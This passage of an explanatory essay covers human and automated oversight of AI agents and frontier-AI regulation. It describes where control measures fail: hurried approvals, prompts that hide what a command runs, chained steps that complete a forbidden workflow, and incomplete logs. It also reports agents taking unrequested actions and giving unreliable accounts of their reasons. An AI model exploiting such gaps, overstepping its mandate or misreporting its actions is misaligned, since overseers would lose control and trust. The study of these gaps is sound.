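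If lawyers behaved like these testers, having them review fewer actions could make the law office safer. A lawyer who reviewed all 500 would stop roughly 6% of the dangerous ones, because 90% of the actions would come after the first 50, and by that point the testers caught only about one dangerous command in 20. A lawyer who reviewed only the 40 irreversible actions might stop 17% of those. That is still a poor result, but the testers were working in a test environment, and a lawyer might be more careful with her own client's documents.

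People also choose to see fewer approval prompts as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that this reflects growing trust, but notes that the default settings required approval for each action. Some users may have wanted the agent to act more independently from the start and taken a while to change the settings.

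Programmers describe their own behavior more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approvals defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

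Two experiments with simulated agents measured how long people take to decide on an agent's actions and which actions they stop. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised an assistant through an imaginary day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

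| Study and type of request | Bad requests | Share stopped | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usual prompt | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 16 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 39 seconds |
| Yan, plain-language description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | About 8 seconds |

The times from Hossain and colleagues are medians, and Yan's is an average. At these speeds, the law office's 500 approvals would take about one to five and a half hours, less than the example assumed.

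The higher success rates in the two simulations may partly reflect how common the bad requests were. A volunteer who has just seen two suspicious requests is likely to look for a third. In an office where one request in 100 is wrong, people have much less reason to stay alert, so Anthropic's test may be more realistic in this respect. The studies also counted different things as bad. In Yan's experiment, 88% of participants who had to approve or reject each action let the assistant phone the airport without being asked to, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

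### What the reviewer needs to see

Some approval requests give the user too little information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a short, routine-looking command that ran a much longer script. Even an attentive user could approve that command without knowing what it did.

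Even a full description of one action may not show whether it is allowed. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the individual invoices into a file, then several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request is forbidden only because of the earlier copying.

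Hossain and colleagues randomly or otherwise assigned 20 volunteers to each of four kinds of request.

Volunteers who saw a short description approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth version had the same facts as the log but connected them in one statement, such as that the agent had built the attachment from individual invoices. Volunteers who saw this version approved 24.2%. The groups may have differed from the start, since the account of the recruitment doesn't rule this out.

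Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Connecting the facts may have reduced bad approvals further, but the plausible effects range from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests when they saw the connected facts (85.8%) than when they saw the short description (91.7%).

The law office could apply this to its 40 irreversible actions. A request to send a file might quote the client's instructions, name the recipient and list the documents the agent used to make the file. At 33 seconds each, the median time for the connected version, 40 such requests would take 22 minutes. Doing the same for all 500 actions would take more than four and a half hours.

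### Standing permission

The framework that sorts actions by damage and reversibility has three groups: actions the agent must never take, actions it may take freely, and actions it must ask about first. The law office might forbid the agent from deleting client files, let it reschedule internal meetings, and require it to ask before filing anything with a court.

Yan tested whether people can write such rules for themselves. One group approved each action. Another set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9. But they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them, and the share of unrequested actions that people stopped was about 20 percentage points lower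 in the group with rules.

The participants had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Part of that gap arises because people who had chosen "never" didn't receive those requests, so the people who answered them were more permissive. This can't explain the whole gap, since 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead in the group with rules. Perhaps people assumed their rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions. Yan also recruited some of the group with rules separately after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed.

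Programmers often make the opposite mistake and write rules that are too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for commands. About 5% of all users allowed any command. Another 43% allowed programs that can run almost any code, which has much the same effect, though a rule that names one program may look narrow to the person who writes it.

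These findings concern people writing rules for themselves. An institution can spend more time on its rules and test them on old cases, though neither study shows how well that would work. Its rules should limit totals as well as single actions. If the law office let the agent make any payment below £500, 40 payments of £499 would comply and cost nearly £20,000. The rules should also cover where information comes from, or the agent could send the invoices to the approved auditor. Like the FDA's change control plans, they should set out the tests a new version of the agent must pass to keep the same permissions.

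Software can also review each action in place of a person. Anthropic made this the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. In the experiment with paid testers, its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is too large to dismiss on that ground alone. The reviewer still let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

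An automated reviewer helps less if it passes the hard decisions back to a person. For a third group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participants. The ten included all seven unrequested actions, but participants stopped only 54% of these.

### Checking an agent's record

The software that connects an agent to email, files and payments can record each time the agent uses them, so the record, unlike an author's statement about AI, need not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. The recorder in Hossain and colleagues' system captures the agent's actual actions and their effects and ignores the agent's own description of them.

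An institution can also check such a record against other evidence. The law office could compare the log with its email server, its bank statement and the court's filing receipts. If the log shows 12 payments and the bank shows 13, the office can investigate the payment missing from the log.

But a log can be incomplete. The recorder may not cover every tool, and a single entry for running a script may represent hundreds of changes. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, one interviewee said it was impossible to see what an agent's helpers, or sub-agents, were doing or what instructions they were following. Hossain and colleagues' system reports missing evidence as "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe, and other record-keepers could do the same. A log of actions also provides little evidence of omissions. If an agent fails to remind a client about a deadline, there may be no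 entry for it.

A more ordinary problem is that logs can be too long for people to review carefully. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, given logs of up to 12 steps, took a median of 39 seconds to decide and still approved about a third of the forbidden requests. Even with only one entry per action, the law office's agent would produce about 10,000 entries in 20 working days. Software can search these for known problems, such as emails to new addresses. People can then read the matches and a random sample, which may catch problems no one thought to search for.

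An agent's own account of its reasons is the least reliable part of the record. An agent might write that it sent the file "because the auditor requested it", but the same system generated that explanation, and it may not describe what led to the action. A reader can check whether the auditor made the request, but can't check in the same way whether the request was why the agent sent the file. AI models' explanations for their verdicts on who wrote a text had a similar weakness. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62.6% of practitioners had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

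Even a good record of an AI agent's actions can't prevent anything until someone reads it. The AI evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which investigators pieced together the agents' unsanctioned conduct only afterwards.

### Rules for the companies that build the models

The law office can limit what its agent does, but it can't easily test the model the agent runs on. Lawmakers face a similar choice over developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They can require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, or to get approval before releasing a model.

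*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. All three states rely on transparency, incident reports and safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will assess and reduce the risks of their models. Three proposals in Congress would go further, but none is law.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement |
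|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent verification, without binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing before release or internal use |
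| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release |

The New York deadline and both states' starting dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California also requires a report to law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a full licensing regime in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three federal proposals would let the government block dangerous models, so even the FRONTIER Act is more than a disclosure rule.

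Agents can take many actions before an incident report is due. If 1,000 offices each used an agent like the law office's, the agents would take 1.5 million consequential actions within a 72-hour deadline and 7.5 million within a 15-day deadline. A developer can correct a fault before reporting it, so the deadline matters most to everyone else, such as a rival developer whose model has the same fault.

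### The best case for approval

Approval is most valuable when a mistake would cause large, irreversible harm. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. It also might not be able to pay for the damage from a catastrophe, which is one of Shavell's main reasons for preferring regulation to liability.

Disclosure rules also let developers set the standards by which others judge them. A developer that promises little in its framework can easily keep its promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that SB 53 holds companies to their commitments but has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of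 the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

In September 2026, ARI and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment, but not specifically for a licence (ARI, 2026).

Approval may also be more practical for frontier models than for expert reports. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposal for assessing models before release, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. A regulator could examine each of their models for weeks, but a court that receives thousands of expert reports can't spend that long on each one.

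### The best case for frameworks and reports

A regulator can approve models sensibly only if it knows which tests predict harm, and nobody yet knows this well. Incident reports can help it learn. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced this problem in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required safeguards and outside audits before release and created a new state board. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he stressed how hard it is to make rules before there is much evidence about the risks, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

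Reports also cover what happens when people use a model. A laboratory test may miss a fault that appears only when a hospital connects an agent to its own records. This is a reason to use both approval and reports, since a regulator can grant a licence and still collect reports later.

A better argument against requiring approval is that a regulator with too few staff must either delay models or approve them without proper tests. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an assessment requirement will be effective only if the agency can keep up with every frontier release. Delay can also harm people. If a new model is better than the old one at finding software flaws, criminals may exploit flaws it could have found while the regulator is still testing it.

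Approval can favour large companies too, especially if its criteria are secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a federal order asks developers to share previews of powerful models with the government before release. The arrangement is officially voluntary. The White House finalised a testing framework for it in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

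Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the current approach a de facto licensing system and notes that it is unclear which models it covers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the framework's secrecy helps the large companies that have read it, while most open-source developers have not. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the current approach. A public law would at least let small developers see whether they needed approval and what they had to show.

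Lawmakers can strengthen reports without requiring a licence. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a federal bill that would make developers preserve forensic records of incidents. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst ones or review the findings, The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

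These measures matter because a count of incident reports is hard to interpret. A developer that reports 20 incidents may have worse models than one that reports two, or it may just be looking harder for them. If customers and politicians punish developers for reporting more incidents, developers will have a reason to look less.

### Where the comparison with courts and journals fails

A regulator can test a finished model before deciding whether to allow its release, so it relies less on prediction than a judge who has to rule before an expert uses AI. This makes licensing a model closer to the FDA's review of a medical device. But a device that reads medical scans has one main job, while a general model can be given tools and tasks by customers that the regulator didn't test.

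Disclosure is a weaker check on AI developers than on expert witnesses. A developer may disclose its framework before release, but the framework describes what the company plans to do, and incident reports, which describe what happened, come only afterwards. Nobody outside the company has an opposing barrister's access to the evidence and right to ask questions.

Developers can't evade a permission rule as easily as authors can, at least at release. A company can't secretly sell a frontier model to the public, so people who never ask for permission would weaken the rule less.

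A company can use an AI agent internally without anyone outside knowing, and the agent can still do harm. A licence that applied only to public release would not cover internal use. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well, with government evaluators working inside the companies. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. A July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.
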